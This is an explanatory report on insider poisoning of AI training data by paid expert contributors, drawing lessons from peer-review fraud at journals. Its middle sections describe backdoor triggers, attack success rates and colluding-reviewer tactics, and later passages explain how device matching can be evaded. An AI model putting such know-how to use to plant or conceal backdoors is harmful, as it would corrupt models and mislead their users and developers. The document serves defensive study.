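# Insider poisoning of AI training data by credentialed experts

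## How experts supply training data and what an insider could do to it

Insider poisoning of training data is the deliberate corruption of an AI model by someone paid to help train it. Developers build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. During pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web. During fine-tuning, which comes later, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Doctors, lawyers, scientists and other professionals write and grade many of these examples, because a layperson cannot tell sound medical advice from advice that only seems sound. This need for expertise also creates the risk, since a developer who needs a cardiologist to write an answer may well need another cardiologist to find the fault in it.

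Contributors are paid to write, rate or correct training examples, and reviewers check the work of others. Contributors seldom deal directly with AI developers. Most work for data vendors, which recruit them and sell their work to developers. Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake AI are among the largest vendors.

### From the job advertisement to the model

Mercor's entry check can be short. Applicants for its *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* listing, which pays $50 to $60 an hour, send a résumé, talk for three minutes with an AI interviewer and complete a brief paid assessment. Other projects require more. Katya, a content marketer, also had to accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine. Such checks can establish who applicants are and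 whether they can do the work, but reveal almost nothing about what they intend to do with the job.

The vendor then adds the physician to a project, perhaps with several hundred other people, and gives her questions of the kind a chatbot user might ask. In one, a user writes that a neighbour has collapsed and is unresponsive. She turns this question into one of three products, depending on the project.

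She may write the ideal reply herself, telling the user to call an ambulance, check for a pulse, start chest compressions and send someone for a defibrillator. Fine-tuning on written answers teaches the model to imitate them by adjusting its internal numbers so that each successive word of her reply becomes more probable, given the question.

Or she may produce preference data, a record of which of two or more model answers a person judged better. The vendor shows her one answer that tells the user to begin compressions at once and another that recommends waiting for the ambulance, and she picks the first. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of such choices. In the standard method, the reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal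 scores mean an even chance, and a two-point lead means about 88%. The developers then use these scores to train the chatbot to give answers that people would probably like. This technique gave ChatGPT its fluency, as The Verge reported in *Feeding the machine* (2025).

The third product is a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring a model's answer during training. OpenAI published an example in a medical benchmark, for a case involving an unresponsive neighbour. The model earns points for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. People who write rubrics told The Verge that refining one often takes ten hours or more. People in the industry said that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. During training, the model attempts each question repeatedly. A grading program, usually another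 language model, checks each attempt against the rubric, and the points become the reward.

A dishonest physician's influence on the model would depend on the type of data they supplied. A false written answer teaches the model one bad reply. A false preference shifts the reward model slightly, and honest choices on similar pairs counteract the shift. A rubric grades every attempt the model makes at its question, so one bad criterion would repeatedly reward the model for meeting it.

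When she has finished, another worker reviews her work. Some workers grade other people's rubrics, and others apply the rubrics to chatbot answers. Vendors can also plant test tasks, which have a known answer or a hidden mark, to catch people who are not doing the job properly. The most valuable work is the hardest to review, because developers sometimes want rubrics only for questions that their models still get wrong, which contributors call "stumpers", and an automated checker of about the same ability as the model is unreliable on those questions.

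The vendor delivers the finished batch to a customer whose name the physician may never learn. Projects go by code names, managers speak only of "the client", and contracts forbid contributors who work out the client's identity from telling even their colleagues, according to 凤凰网. This secrecy makes it harder for a saboteur to pick a target. It also keeps the developer from knowing who worked on the batch, unless the vendor hands over a provenance log, a record of who created, changed and approved each example, and when. Subcontracting can make the workers even harder to identify. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese market, describes a 5-million-yuan order passing through layers of subcontractors until the price per item is 1.5 to 3 yuan. The developer then combines the batch with data from its other vendors and trains on the mixture.

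### The size of the industry and what it pays

Nobody publishes good statistics on the whole market. Investors and insiders told The Verge that AI developers were spending more than $10 billion on data in 2025, the vast majority of it from about five companies. Mercor took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The Information, which saw the financial documents, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the top customers. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) puts Handshake's annualised gross revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion. *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, from the investment research firm Sacra, puts Scale AI at $1.5 billion and Surge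 AI at $1.2 billion.

*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by Mercor's chief executive (Foody, 2026), refers to "more than five million experts in our network". Far fewer are at work at any one time; the company has elsewhere given a figure of about 30,000 professionals a week. The smaller figure matters more for security because only people with live tasks can handle the data. The larger network can supply a replacement, honest or not, at short notice.

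Pay varies greatly. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared each platform's median advertised hourly rate on 4 December 2026.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
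| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Part of the spread probably reflects the countries in which each platform hires. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The median advertised rate is $50, based on figures in AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*.

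Advertised rates don't reliably predict what contributors earn, however. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started, and a later, harder one paid $8 an hour less. Many contributors in the same investigation said that time limits shrank and pay fell as a project went on. This insecurity gives people a reason to cut corners. The pay also matters to anyone planning an attack, because an infiltrator would be paid for every hour worked.

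### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoned example is a training example that someone has made or altered on purpose to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. The simplest kind affects the model's behaviour in all contexts. If enough medical answers in the training data praise one company's drug, for example, the model may come to favour that drug in all its advice, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of detecting the bias.

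A backdoor is harder to find because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Suppose the physician writes correct emergency advice, except that she leaves out chest compressions whenever the user's message contains an odd phrase. A model that learns this pattern will pass every test without the phrase. The usual measure of a backdoor is attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. If testers put the phrase into 200 questions and the model omits compressions from 150 of its answers, the rate is 75%.

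*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who wants the attack to succeed often when a trigger is present and the model's behaviour to stay unchanged when it is absent. In the experiments, triggers made models produce gibberish, switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. As few as 250 poisoned documents in pretraining were enough to produce the gibberish. The paper assumes that the attacker can already alter a fixed number of training examples at will, whereas a contributor would have to get hired, receive suitable tasks and get the altered examples through review.

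### Four kinds of bad contributor

Most bad training data is unintentional. A careless contributor just wants to finish the task. Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, complained that earlier vendors' poorly paid workers lacked relevant backgrounds and mislabelled much of the data. Careless errors can affect any task the person works on, but they mostly don't follow a common pattern, and other people's accurate examples dilute them, so the developer ends up with a somewhat worse model. Random mistakes are unlikely to all be tied to a single trigger.

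Some contributors cheat to get paid without doing the work. 凤凰网 reports the case of a retail specialist who had to write questions that would stump a chatbot, and whose time allowance fell from eight hours a task to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her question harder, and had another chatbot check whether the result read like AI writing. Data vendors forbid this because they sell verified human expertise, and they have dismissed contributors over it. A cheat does not care what the model learns, but like a saboteur she must be able to hand in work that only looks normal. The specialist's case also shows that the monitoring software could record her hours but could not establish who had done the thinking. A cheat who works as a reviewer may approve examples she has not read, which helps any saboteur earlier in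 the process.

A lone saboteur wants to change how the model behaves, and could be motivated by revenge, conviction or a third party's money. Resentment is common in this workforce. One documentary director with an Emmy compared the job to being handed a shovel to dig one's own grave. But resentment is a long way from sabotage, and the people who expressed it also said they needed the income. A lone saboteur is also limited by how much they can produce. Someone who works 20 hours a week and spends ten hours on each rubric completes two a week, or about a hundred in a year if the project lasts that long. They could produce more written answers, which take less time, or preference judgements, which can take minutes. For any of these, the saboteur needs the vendor to offer tasks on the right subject and a stranger to approve the work.

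A group of insiders can pursue the same end, or a paying sponsor's, by colluding, which means cooperating secretly when their judgements are supposed to be independent. A group can produce more poisoned examples than one person, but its larger advantage is that one member may review another's work. How much this helps depends on how the vendor assigns reviews. If ten of the 300 people on a project conspire and the vendor picks reviewers at random, an accomplice will review a given poisoned example about 3% of the time (nine chances in 299). The odds are much higher if reviewers choose tasks from an open queue, and a conspirator who runs the project can assign the review to an accomplice. Getting several members hired does not look difficult. One screenwriter found Mercor through a link that a colleague had posted in a Facebook group for Writers Guild members, so acquaintances already join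 the same vendor with no plan to collude.

### Why fraud in journals is relevant evidence

Little public evidence shows how saboteurs or coordinated groups would fare inside a data vendor. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, who "could potentially be infiltrated", and that the practical feasibility of such an attack is "less well studied" than that of tampering with the public web. Experiments can measure the effect of poisoned examples already in a training set, but not how many would get past real reviewers working to deadlines.

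Scientific journals, computer science conferences and judged sports have faced a version of this problem for much longer. Each relies on credentialed people to make judgements that the organisers cannot easily repeat, and each assumes that those people act independently. Some did not, and investigators later worked out how they got past the checks and for how long. The literature on data poisoning has few records of real cases like these.

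The roles in journal publishing correspond fairly well to those at a data vendor. A journal's author corresponds to the contributor, who submits the work, and its reviewer to the data reviewer, who recommends accepting, correcting or rejecting it. The editor, who chooses the reviewers and makes the decision, corresponds to the vendor's project lead, who hands out tasks, sets the instructions and can remove people. This last match is the loosest, because a vendor can divide an editor's powers among several managers and a piece of software. Working conditions also differ, since journal reviewers are usually unpaid and unmonitored, while a vendor can time its contributors to the second. Any reader who suspects a published paper can examine it decades later, but outsiders hardly ever see a training example.

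Journal fraud differs from data poisoning mainly in motive. Journal fraudsters wanted publications and the jobs, promotions and fees that publications bring, not to damage the reader. A fraudulent paper has to carry its beneficiary's name, so an investigator can start from who gained, but a saboteur needs no credit. Journal fraud also tends to be poor work produced in bulk, because its producers profit from volume, while a poisoned example may be excellent in every respect but one. A saboteur should therefore be harder to catch than a journal fraudster. The desire for career or financial gain is also far more common than the desire to corrupt a model, so the amount of journal fraud doesn't indicate how many contributors are saboteurs. The journal cases are better evidence of how well credential checks and peer review withstand deliberate attempts to beat them. Vote trading in judged sports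 is a slightly closer match on motive, because the judge wants to change the result.

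## False reviewer identities in journals

Many journals ask authors to suggest reviewers for their papers, which saves editors time in specialised fields. Jennifer Nyborg, a biochemist at Colorado State University, said that most journals she submits to request at least five names. The author supplies an e-mail address with each name. ScholarOne, a submission system that several large publishers use, sends an invitation with login details to that address. In 2014, whoever received the invitation could sign in under the name the author had supplied, with no further identity check, according to *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*, a *Nature* feature reprinted by *Scientific American*.

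Hyung-In Moon, a medicinal-plant researcher in South Korea, reviewed his own work by suggesting reviewers to journals. He named both real scientists and pseudonyms, often with email addresses that led to himself or his colleagues. The reviews were mostly favourable but included some suggestions for improvement, as genuine reviews do. The journal's editor became suspicious only because the reviews often came back within 24 hours. Moon confessed in 2012, and several journals retracted 28 papers.

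### The Journal of Vibration and Control

A larger case came to light a year later at the *Journal of Vibration and Control*, an engineering journal. It involved a peer-review ring centred on Peter Chen, an associate professor at Taiwan's National Pingtung University of Education. The journal's publisher, SAGE, found that he had opened several accounts in its ScholarOne system under aliases, each with its own e-mail address. Some of the ring's reviewers were invented. Others were real scientists whose identities Chen had assumed, according to The New York Times' *Science Journal Pulls 60 Papers in Peer-Review Fraud*. At least once, Chen reviewed his own paper under an alias.

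This was possible because the editor relied on authors to suggest reviewers. For most of the papers SAGE later retracted, the journal used only reviewers the authors had nominated. Two or three favourable reports normally count as independent confirmation of one another, but not if one person can write them all.

In May 2013 an author told the editor-in-chief, Ali Nayfeh, that two people claiming to be reviewers had e-mailed him about his submission. Reviewers don't normally contact authors, and these two had written from generic Gmail accounts. SAGE wrote to the Gmail addresses and to the institutional addresses of the scientists whose names the accounts used, asking for proof of identity and a list of publications. One scientist replied that he had not sent the e-mail and did not work in the field.

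SAGE then traced every paper that the owners of the two accounts had supposedly written or reviewed. It compared the wording of the reviews, the reference lists, the details of the suggested reviewers and the time each review had taken. Some reviews had taken only a few minutes. Each suspicious account led to others, until SAGE had a list of 130 accounts. It also found that authors on the list were reviewing and citing one another at an abnormal rate.

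The inquiry took 14 months and involved about 20 people from SAGE's editorial, legal and production departments. SAGE announced the 60 retractions in July 2014, in a statement reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Academic Journals* (2014). The statement includes the length of the inquiry but not the number of accounts, and the figure of 130 comes from press reports that drew on information from SAGE's spokeswoman. The earliest of the 60 papers had appeared online in April 2010, so the ring had been getting papers accepted for about three years before anyone reported it.

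It is still unclear how many people took part. SAGE wrote to all 130 accounts and received no replies. Chen, who had resigned from his university in February 2014, later took sole responsibility, but SAGE thought other scientists might have been involved. It retracted every paper with at least one implicated author or reviewer, even if the other authors knew nothing of the ring. The 60 retractions are therefore a measure of how far the compromised reviewing had spread, and only weak evidence of how many papers were scientifically wrong.

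The delay would matter more to an AI developer than it did to SAGE. A publisher can retract a paper years later and attach a notice to it. If a data vendor took 14 months to identify the examples a false reviewer had approved, its customer would probably have trained at least one model on them by then. Deleting the examples would not remove their effect from that model.

### The checks that followed

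Springer's case also began with a person, an editor-in-chief who in November 2014 noticed irregularities in the contact details of suggested reviewers, including real researchers' names with doubtful e-mail addresses. Springer examined articles whose authors had suggested reviewers and found "fabricated peer review reports", according to its statement, *Retraction of articles from Springer journals* (2015). In August 2015, it announced that it was retracting 64 papers from 10 journals.

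The authors may not have written all of these reports. A Springer spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the publisher suspected some came from agencies that authors pay to edit and submit their papers (*64 more papers retracted for fake reviews, this time from Springer journals*, 2015). An agency that reviews its own clients' papers can offer them quick acceptance, and can do this at many journals.

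Springer responded by having its editorial offices check more reviewers' credentials. Some journals would also ask for an institutional e-mail address, or for the reviewer's identifier in Scopus, a large database of publications. An institutional address shows that a university has given someone an e-mail account. A Scopus identifier shows that a researcher of that name has published, but an impostor can copy it as easily as the name, so it doesn't confirm who is answering the e-mail.

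Later checks also found fake reviews that the first inquiry had missed. Springer's 2015 retractions included papers from the cancer journal *Tumor Biology*, which retracted another 25 in 2016 for compromised review and other problems. Springer then began to screen new papers before production and found more names of fake reviewers. Retraction Watch's *A new record* (2017) describes how a manual search for their earlier reviews led to 107 further retractions in April 2017. Springer said that the extent of the fraud had not been obvious in 2015. By April 2017, publishers had retracted about 450 papers for fake reviews, up from the 250 that Retraction Watch had counted in August 2015.

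Lloyd (2026), a member of a publishers' working group on researcher identity, wrote in April that most editorial platforms still accepted personal e-mail addresses as proof of identity. Some send a confirmation link, which proves only that the user controls the inbox. The group's earlier report, STM's *Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), distinguishes confidence that a real, known person controls an account from evidence that the person is a genuine researcher. A passport check can confirm who the user is without showing that they are a researcher, and an impressive publication list could belong to someone else if nobody has checked whose it is.

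STM also asked 12 publishers how often they encountered ten kinds of identity fraud. Fake accounts with free e-mail addresses were the most common. Dishonest people using their own e-mail addresses came second, and no identity check would have stopped them. Shared accounts came ninth. STM asked for educated guesses, so the order is only a rough guide. The low rank of account sharing probably doesn't carry over to data vendors. A fraudster has little reason to borrow an account at a journal that gives one to anybody with an e-mail address, but where entry checks are stricter, an account that has already passed them is worth paying for.

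### What device records can show

The BMJ Group had different evidence when it retracted most of a 2019 special issue of the *Journal of Medical Genetics* on cancer immunotherapy in April 2026. BMJ Group's *Bulk of journal’s guest edited special issue content retracted* lists seven of the issue's eight papers and the editorial introducing them. The guest editor had chosen the peer reviewers, most of them from Nanjing University, where several of the papers' authors also worked.

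The retraction notice also cited "improbable device use" in many of the articles. Caroline White, a BMJ Group spokeswoman, said this happens when two supposedly independent people use the same device. She declined to explain further, citing legal concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *BMJ retracts most of a special issue for ‘compromised’ peer review*. She said tools that became available only in the past two or three years had revealed the problems. By then other researchers had cited the retracted articles nearly 350 times.

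The simplest way for a website to recognise a returning device is with a cookie, a small file that the site leaves in the browser and reads on the next visit. A site can also combine details that the browser reveals, such as the operating system, screen size, installed fonts and time zone, into a "fingerprint" that few other devices share. The network address is weaker evidence, because everyone in a university building may appear to have the same one. The BMJ Group has not disclosed which of these methods it used, so outsiders can't judge how reliable its matches were.

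A good device match shows that two accounts were open on the same machine, but not who was using it. If an author's account and a reviewer's account share a laptop, the author may have written the review, but a colleague may have borrowed the laptop or an assistant may have submitted paperwork for both people. The device record is more persuasive alongside other evidence, and in the BMJ case the guest editor's choice of reviewers supported the same conclusion.

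Chance matches also become a problem when a vendor compares every pair of people. A project of 300 people has 44,850 pairs. If one innocent pair in 10,000 shared a fingerprint, perhaps because an employer had issued identical laptops, the vendor could expect four or five false matches. If it compared only people who had reviewed each other's work, and there were 3,000 such pairs, it could expect 0.3.

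The opposite error, missing real fraud, is harder to fix. Two conspirators who work on their own laptops in different cities leave no match, however closely they coordinate. One person can also avoid a match by using a separate computer and internet connection for each identity. Device records are therefore good at catching people who didn't expect anyone to compare the records, which probably describes most authors and reviewers in 2018.

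### Verified accounts for sale

Data vendors check identity more thoroughly than journals do. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, collects a contributor's name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details before assigning work. It also records device and browser information and network addresses, according to the privacy company DeleteMe, so it has the data to make comparisons like the BMJ Group's. These checks make it difficult to register an invented person, but they are much less useful when a real person registers and somebody else does the work.

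AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how this happens. Its reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members, posing as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. Felix, a man with a Kenyan phone number, asked for Bartolome's details to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Felix connected through a residential proxy, which made his internet traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. Outlier texted a confirmation to Bartolome's phone and then asked for his photo ID. The reporters stopped there. Had they gone on, Outlier would have received a Spanish resident's genuine ID, and Felix would have had an account to use or sell.

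The trade exists because pay depends on where the account holder lives. Workers in countries with low rates want access to European and North American accounts, and some owners will split the earnings. When the reporters advertised for someone to work on an account for 40% of its pay, six people from Kenya replied. One said the Canadian owner of his current account gave him 50%. Another said he had worked on an Italian account until the project ended.

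Much of this evidence comes from the sellers themselves. Felix's claim of ten new accounts a day may be exaggerated, and another seller took $100 from the reporters without handing over an account. But other reporting suggests that the market is more than a scam on buyers. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. Business Insider also obtained internal documents showing that Scale AI had struggled for years with fraudulent and duplicate accounts and, to curb cheating, had barred users in some countries from projects.

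The platforms catch some of it. One man, who said he managed a team of workers in Kenya, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out why, though he was sure his proxies were not to blame. A proxy hides a network address but not the computer itself, so Outlier may have linked the accounts through shared devices. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor before they can work and watches for suspicious behaviour afterwards. It did not directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks.

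For someone who wants to poison training data, a rented account offers access without the required credentials and cover if the vendor investigates. Suppose a licensed physician passes every check and then lets a stranger use her login. The vendor's provenance log will attribute the stranger's examples to her, and she may not know what was in them. The sellers AlgorithmWatch described mentioned accounts for subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry, but none offered a doctor's or lawyer's account. A stranger without medical training would also have to produce work that a medical reviewer would accept, although capable chatbots have made that much easier.

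Lloyd argues that small costs can stop most identity fraud in journals, because the businesses behind it depend on creating identities cheaply and in bulk. The same costs should hurt people who sell contributor accounts by the dozen, but they would do less to stop a saboteur, who may need only one account and can pay well for it.

A vendor could repeat its identity check during the work, for example by asking at random moments for a live photograph and comparing it with the contributor's ID. This would make it harder to work through someone else's account while the account holder is unavailable, but it would fail if the account holder stayed available to take the photograph and kept passing the tasks along. Login codes have the same weakness, and STM concedes that publishers have no straightforward defence against a user who deliberately lets someone else into an account.

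Even perfect identity checks would miss people who use their own names and do their own work. In 2015, Retraction Watch reported that editors at journals published by Hindawi had themselves faked reviewers' e-mails for more than 30 papers.

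## Colluding editors at PLOS ONE and Frontiers

Editors who want to help a friend can send the friend's paper to other friends, who review it under their real names, so they have little need for fake reviewers. A project lead at a data vendor could do much the same with training examples, so it matters how often editors have misused their powers and how the misuse was noticed.

Unlike most journals, PLOS ONE discloses which editor handled each paper, so researchers know far more about its editors than about most others. It is a "mega-journal", which publishes a huge number of papers from almost every branch of science. Thousands of volunteers called academic editors run the peer review and make the decisions, supported by 22 paid editors, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Footprints of a fraudulent system*. The paid staff get involved in a decision only as far as the academic editor asks them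 to.

### From one prolific author to a network

In March 2022, a PLOS ONE editor handling agriculture manuscripts noticed that one author had submitted at least 40 papers in ten months. He told the journal's ethics team, which started with a list of 50 papers, compared the names of authors and academic editors, and found the same names recurring. Within a month the list had grown to more than 300 submissions, all received since 2020, and the journal had published about 100 of them.

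Renee Hoch, who managed the team, told Retraction Watch that the problem lay in how the papers had got through review. The team was not looking at duplicated images or plagiarised text, the usual signs of a paper mill (a business that sells mass-produced or fabricated research papers). Authors often asked for a particular academic editor, and neither side disclosed that they had recently written papers together or worked at the same institution. The editor then invited reviewers who also had undisclosed ties to the authors. Hoch said that any one of these papers might not look too bad, and that the pattern became really concerning only across a group of 100 or 300.

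Authors requested the same academic editor in a quarter of the submissions, and that editor handled more than 30. PLOS ONE had given authors the kind of influence that failed at the *Journal of Vibration and Control*, but went further by letting them nominate the person who makes the decision. About three-quarters of the implicated editors had joined the board since 2020, when the suspect submissions began to arrive, and they had published with one another, sometimes extensively. The dates are consistent with editors joining to help the scheme, but also with colleagues simply recruiting colleagues.

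The submissions listed more than 1,700 authors. About 75% of them appeared only once, and Hoch thought they were probably not responsible. A core of 41 authors and academic editors had each taken part in ten or more submissions. Many of the others may have done real research without knowing how their paper came to be accepted.

PLOS ONE retracted the first 20 papers in August 2022 and planned to deal with the rest in batches about two weeks apart. The notices all gave the same reason, "concerns about authorship, competing interests, and peer review". Hoch said the journal did not know exactly what had happened, and speculated that a group had been offering to help authors get published.

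Three corresponding authors replied to Retraction Watch, and all of them disputed the retractions. One said they did not know the reason and that the review had followed strict procedures. Another denied that anyone on the team had ever written a paper with the editor. The third said they had requested two other editors and learned who had handled the paper only when it was published. If that is true, the paper did not reach that editor through an author's request, though the editor might have sought it out. The retraction notices were too general for an outsider to check any of these replies.

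### How many retractions are too many

The 2022 investigation started when one editor noticed one author, and it spread only to papers connected with that first case. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined all of the journal's editors. The study matched records of the 276,956 papers PLOS ONE had published since 2006 with the 702 it had retracted by early 2024. It then tested, for each of 18,329 editors, whether the number of retracted papers they had accepted could be due to chance.

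The expected number of retractions depends on how many papers an editor handled and when, because the journal has retracted a larger share of its papers from some years than from others. The researchers used a Poisson binomial test, which allows each paper to have its own probability of retraction. Suppose an editor accepted 200 papers in a year from which the journal retracted 0.1%, and another 200 in a year from which it retracted 0.4%. The expected number of retractions is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. When the individual probabilities are this small, the chance of exactly *k* retractions is very close to e^−1/*k*!. The chance of ten or more retractions is therefore about 0.00000011, or one in nine million.

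Ten is an extreme case, but smaller excesses are harder to judge because, among thousands of editors, a few will be well above their expected number by chance. The table shows what chance alone would produce if the expected number were 1 for each of the 18,329 editors.

| Retractions | Chance of at least this many | Editors reaching it by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 12 | 1,472 |
| 5 | 1 in 273 | 67 |
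| 7 | 1 in 12,000 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 9 million | 0.002 |

Researchers often call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Applying that rule to 18,329 honest editors could wrongly flag as many as 916 of them. The rule would also be too strict with individual editors. The average PLOS ONE editor handled 15 papers and could expect about 0.04 retractions, so a single retraction would be enough to flag them.

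Richardson and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the editors from least to most probable result and sets a probability limit of *k* × 0.05/18,329 for place *k*. The limit is about one in 367,000 for first place and about one in 16,700 for place 22. The procedure flags the lowest-ranked editor whose result is within the limit for their place, along with everyone ranked above them. On average, no more than about 5% of the editors it flags should be there by luck. With 22 editors flagged, the editor in the example would need eight retractions to join them, since seven would fall just short.

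The test flagged 22 editors. The researchers repeated it using critical comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published papers, and flagged 33, some of whom were already on the first list. Adding editors whose own submissions had gone to other flagged editors unusually often brought the total to 45, or 0.25% of all the editors. Those 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers and 30.2% of the papers it retracted.

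The 45 editors accepted about 3,600 papers, of which the journal retracted 212, or about 6%. For the other editors, the rate was about 0.18%. Some of that gap reflects the selection method, because the researchers picked most of the 45 for having too many retracted or criticised papers. Editors whom the test did not flag accepted the other 490 retracted papers, so removing all 45 at the start would have left most of the retracted papers in place.

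The connections between the 45 editors are harder to attribute to luck. Twenty-five of them had written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. One group of editors, based in four countries and serving between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal later retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted. Richardson and colleagues also looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors more often than chance would explain, and found 21 such authors for the editors with too many retractions. That is probably an undercount, because they could reliably identify only 8.8% of the journal's authors.

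PLOS ONE is supposed to assign editors more or less at random. The researchers, one of whom had been a PLOS ONE editor, explain in a footnote that authors can still get the editor they want because the journal accepts recommendations and has trouble finding a willing editor for most papers.

The same test also flagged 53 editors for retractions across the ten Hindawi journals with the most retracted and criticised papers. Six of these editors were flagged at more than one journal.

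### The editors whom Nature named

The study didn't name anyone, but *Nature*'s news team used public records to identify five of the editors with the most retractions. Those five had accepted about 15% of all the papers PLOS ONE had retracted up to 14 July 2025. Three of the five belonged to the group who handled one another's papers, which *Nature* put at 19 people. The blog post *Bad apples identified* quotes *Nature*'s article at length.

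Shahid Farooq, a plant biologist at Harran University in Turkey, had the most retractions. PLOS ONE retracted 52 of the 79 papers he edited between 2019 and 2023, compared with about 0.2 expected at the journal's average rate. It also retracted seven papers he had co-written. Farooq told *Nature* that he had based his decisions on the reviewers' reports and had no tools for detecting conflicts of interest. He has stopped editing altogether, complaining that publishers "act as if they're innocent" once somebody raises a problem.

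Zhihan Lv, a virtual reality researcher formerly at Uppsala University, edited 54 papers for PLOS ONE, which retracted 43 of them. A Springer Nature journal retracted 24 of the 26 papers in a special issue he had guest-edited, including one of his own. Lv said he had not realised at the time that submitting work to his own issue was a conflict of interest. PLOS ONE removed both men from its board in 2022, Pesquisa FAPESP reports, and has since barred all five editors.

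### Why the test needs fraud that someone has already found

Lv's record also illustrates the main weakness of the test, which is that an editor whose bad papers nobody has yet questioned would score zero, just like a careful one. Of Lv's 43 retractions, 31 came in 2025, so the data that Richardson and colleagues downloaded in early 2024 could have included at most 12. The number rose because the journal had dealt with more of his papers, not because his editing had changed, since he had left the board years earlier.

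Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that they could count only reported fraud, and that experts believe most paper-mill products remain undetected. Journals also differ in how readily they retract. According to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), differences between publishers can reflect their policies and practices as well as their rates of misconduct. Retraction rates also vary by field, so an editor in a field with many retractions will have more. Richardson and colleagues had enough data to check for this effect only in cell biology, where their conclusions held.

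The one-in-nine-million figure also exaggerates how surprising ten retractions are, because the calculation treats retractions as independent events, which they often aren't. A journal that loses confidence in an editor may review everything that editor accepted, so one decision can lead to ten retractions. Richardson and colleagues themselves found that journals now issue most retraction notices in batches of more than ten. Even a correct figure would give the probability of such a cluster arising by chance, not the probability that the editor is innocent.

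The test's results for the group of 19 partly repeat what PLOS ONE had already found. The retraction notices on their papers use the wording from the 2022 investigation, which had started from the names of authors and editors. PubPeer comments are better corroboration because they come from outside the journal, although readers may also search an editor's other papers after finding a bad one.

Fast acceptance is one warning sign of collusion that doesn't depend on retractions. Richardson and colleagues tested it by counting papers accepted within 30 days of submission. This flagged 88 editors, but only seven authors whose papers went to those editors unusually often. They concluded that speed was a weaker sign of collusion at PLOS ONE than retractions or comments. The journal had once encouraged its editors to work quickly, so some of the 88 may simply have been following that guidance.

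Repeated dealings between the same people are another sign of collusion. *Quantifying the distribution of editorial power and manuscript decision bias* (Petersen, 2017) examined 141,986 PLOS ONE papers and their 6,934 editors, measuring how often the same authors turned up among an editor's papers and how often those papers cited the editor's own research. Both were statistically related to editors' decisions, and the effects grew the longer an editor had served. Petersen took this as a sign of misused power across the editorial board, but declined to accuse individuals because that would require investigating each case. A network of old friends with shared interests could produce the same numbers.

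A data vendor would be in a position closer to Petersen's than to Richardson and colleagues'. It knows who submitted and approved every example, but has no public list of examples that turned out to be poisoned. Instead of such a list, it could use failures on planted test items, provided saboteurs fail them more often than other people do.

### The reader who checked the names at Frontiers

Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, prints the reviewers' names on every paper it accepts. A reader of one of these papers recognised that a reviewer might have a conflict of interest and told the editorial office. Anyone can check for such conflicts without inside information by searching for papers that a reviewer and an author have written together, then seeing whether the article discloses the connection.

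Frontiers then examined the authors' earlier submissions, published papers and co-author networks. In July 2025 it announced that about 35 authors appeared to be colluding. It was retracting 122 articles in five journals over undisclosed conflicts of interest and manipulated citations. *Frontiers' Research Integrity team uncovers peer review manipulation network* (2025) adds that the network had published more than 4,000 articles with seven other publishers.

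Frontiers said only that those 4,000 articles deserved scrutiny, and it offered to share its method with other publishers on request. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the articles had problems in peer review. If the count is roughly right, the 122 retracted articles make up about 3% of the network's known output, and a publisher looking only at its own records would have seen a small part of the pattern. A data vendor would have the same limited view if a group spread its work across several competitors.

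Most of the 122 articles were published in 2022, two and a half to three and a half years before the retractions began. Frontiers asked reviewers and editors to declare conflicts of interest, but in 2022 it had no system for checking their declarations. It has since added one to its manuscript-screening software. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, a letter responding to Richardson and colleagues, also favours using software to look for implausible ties between authors and editors.

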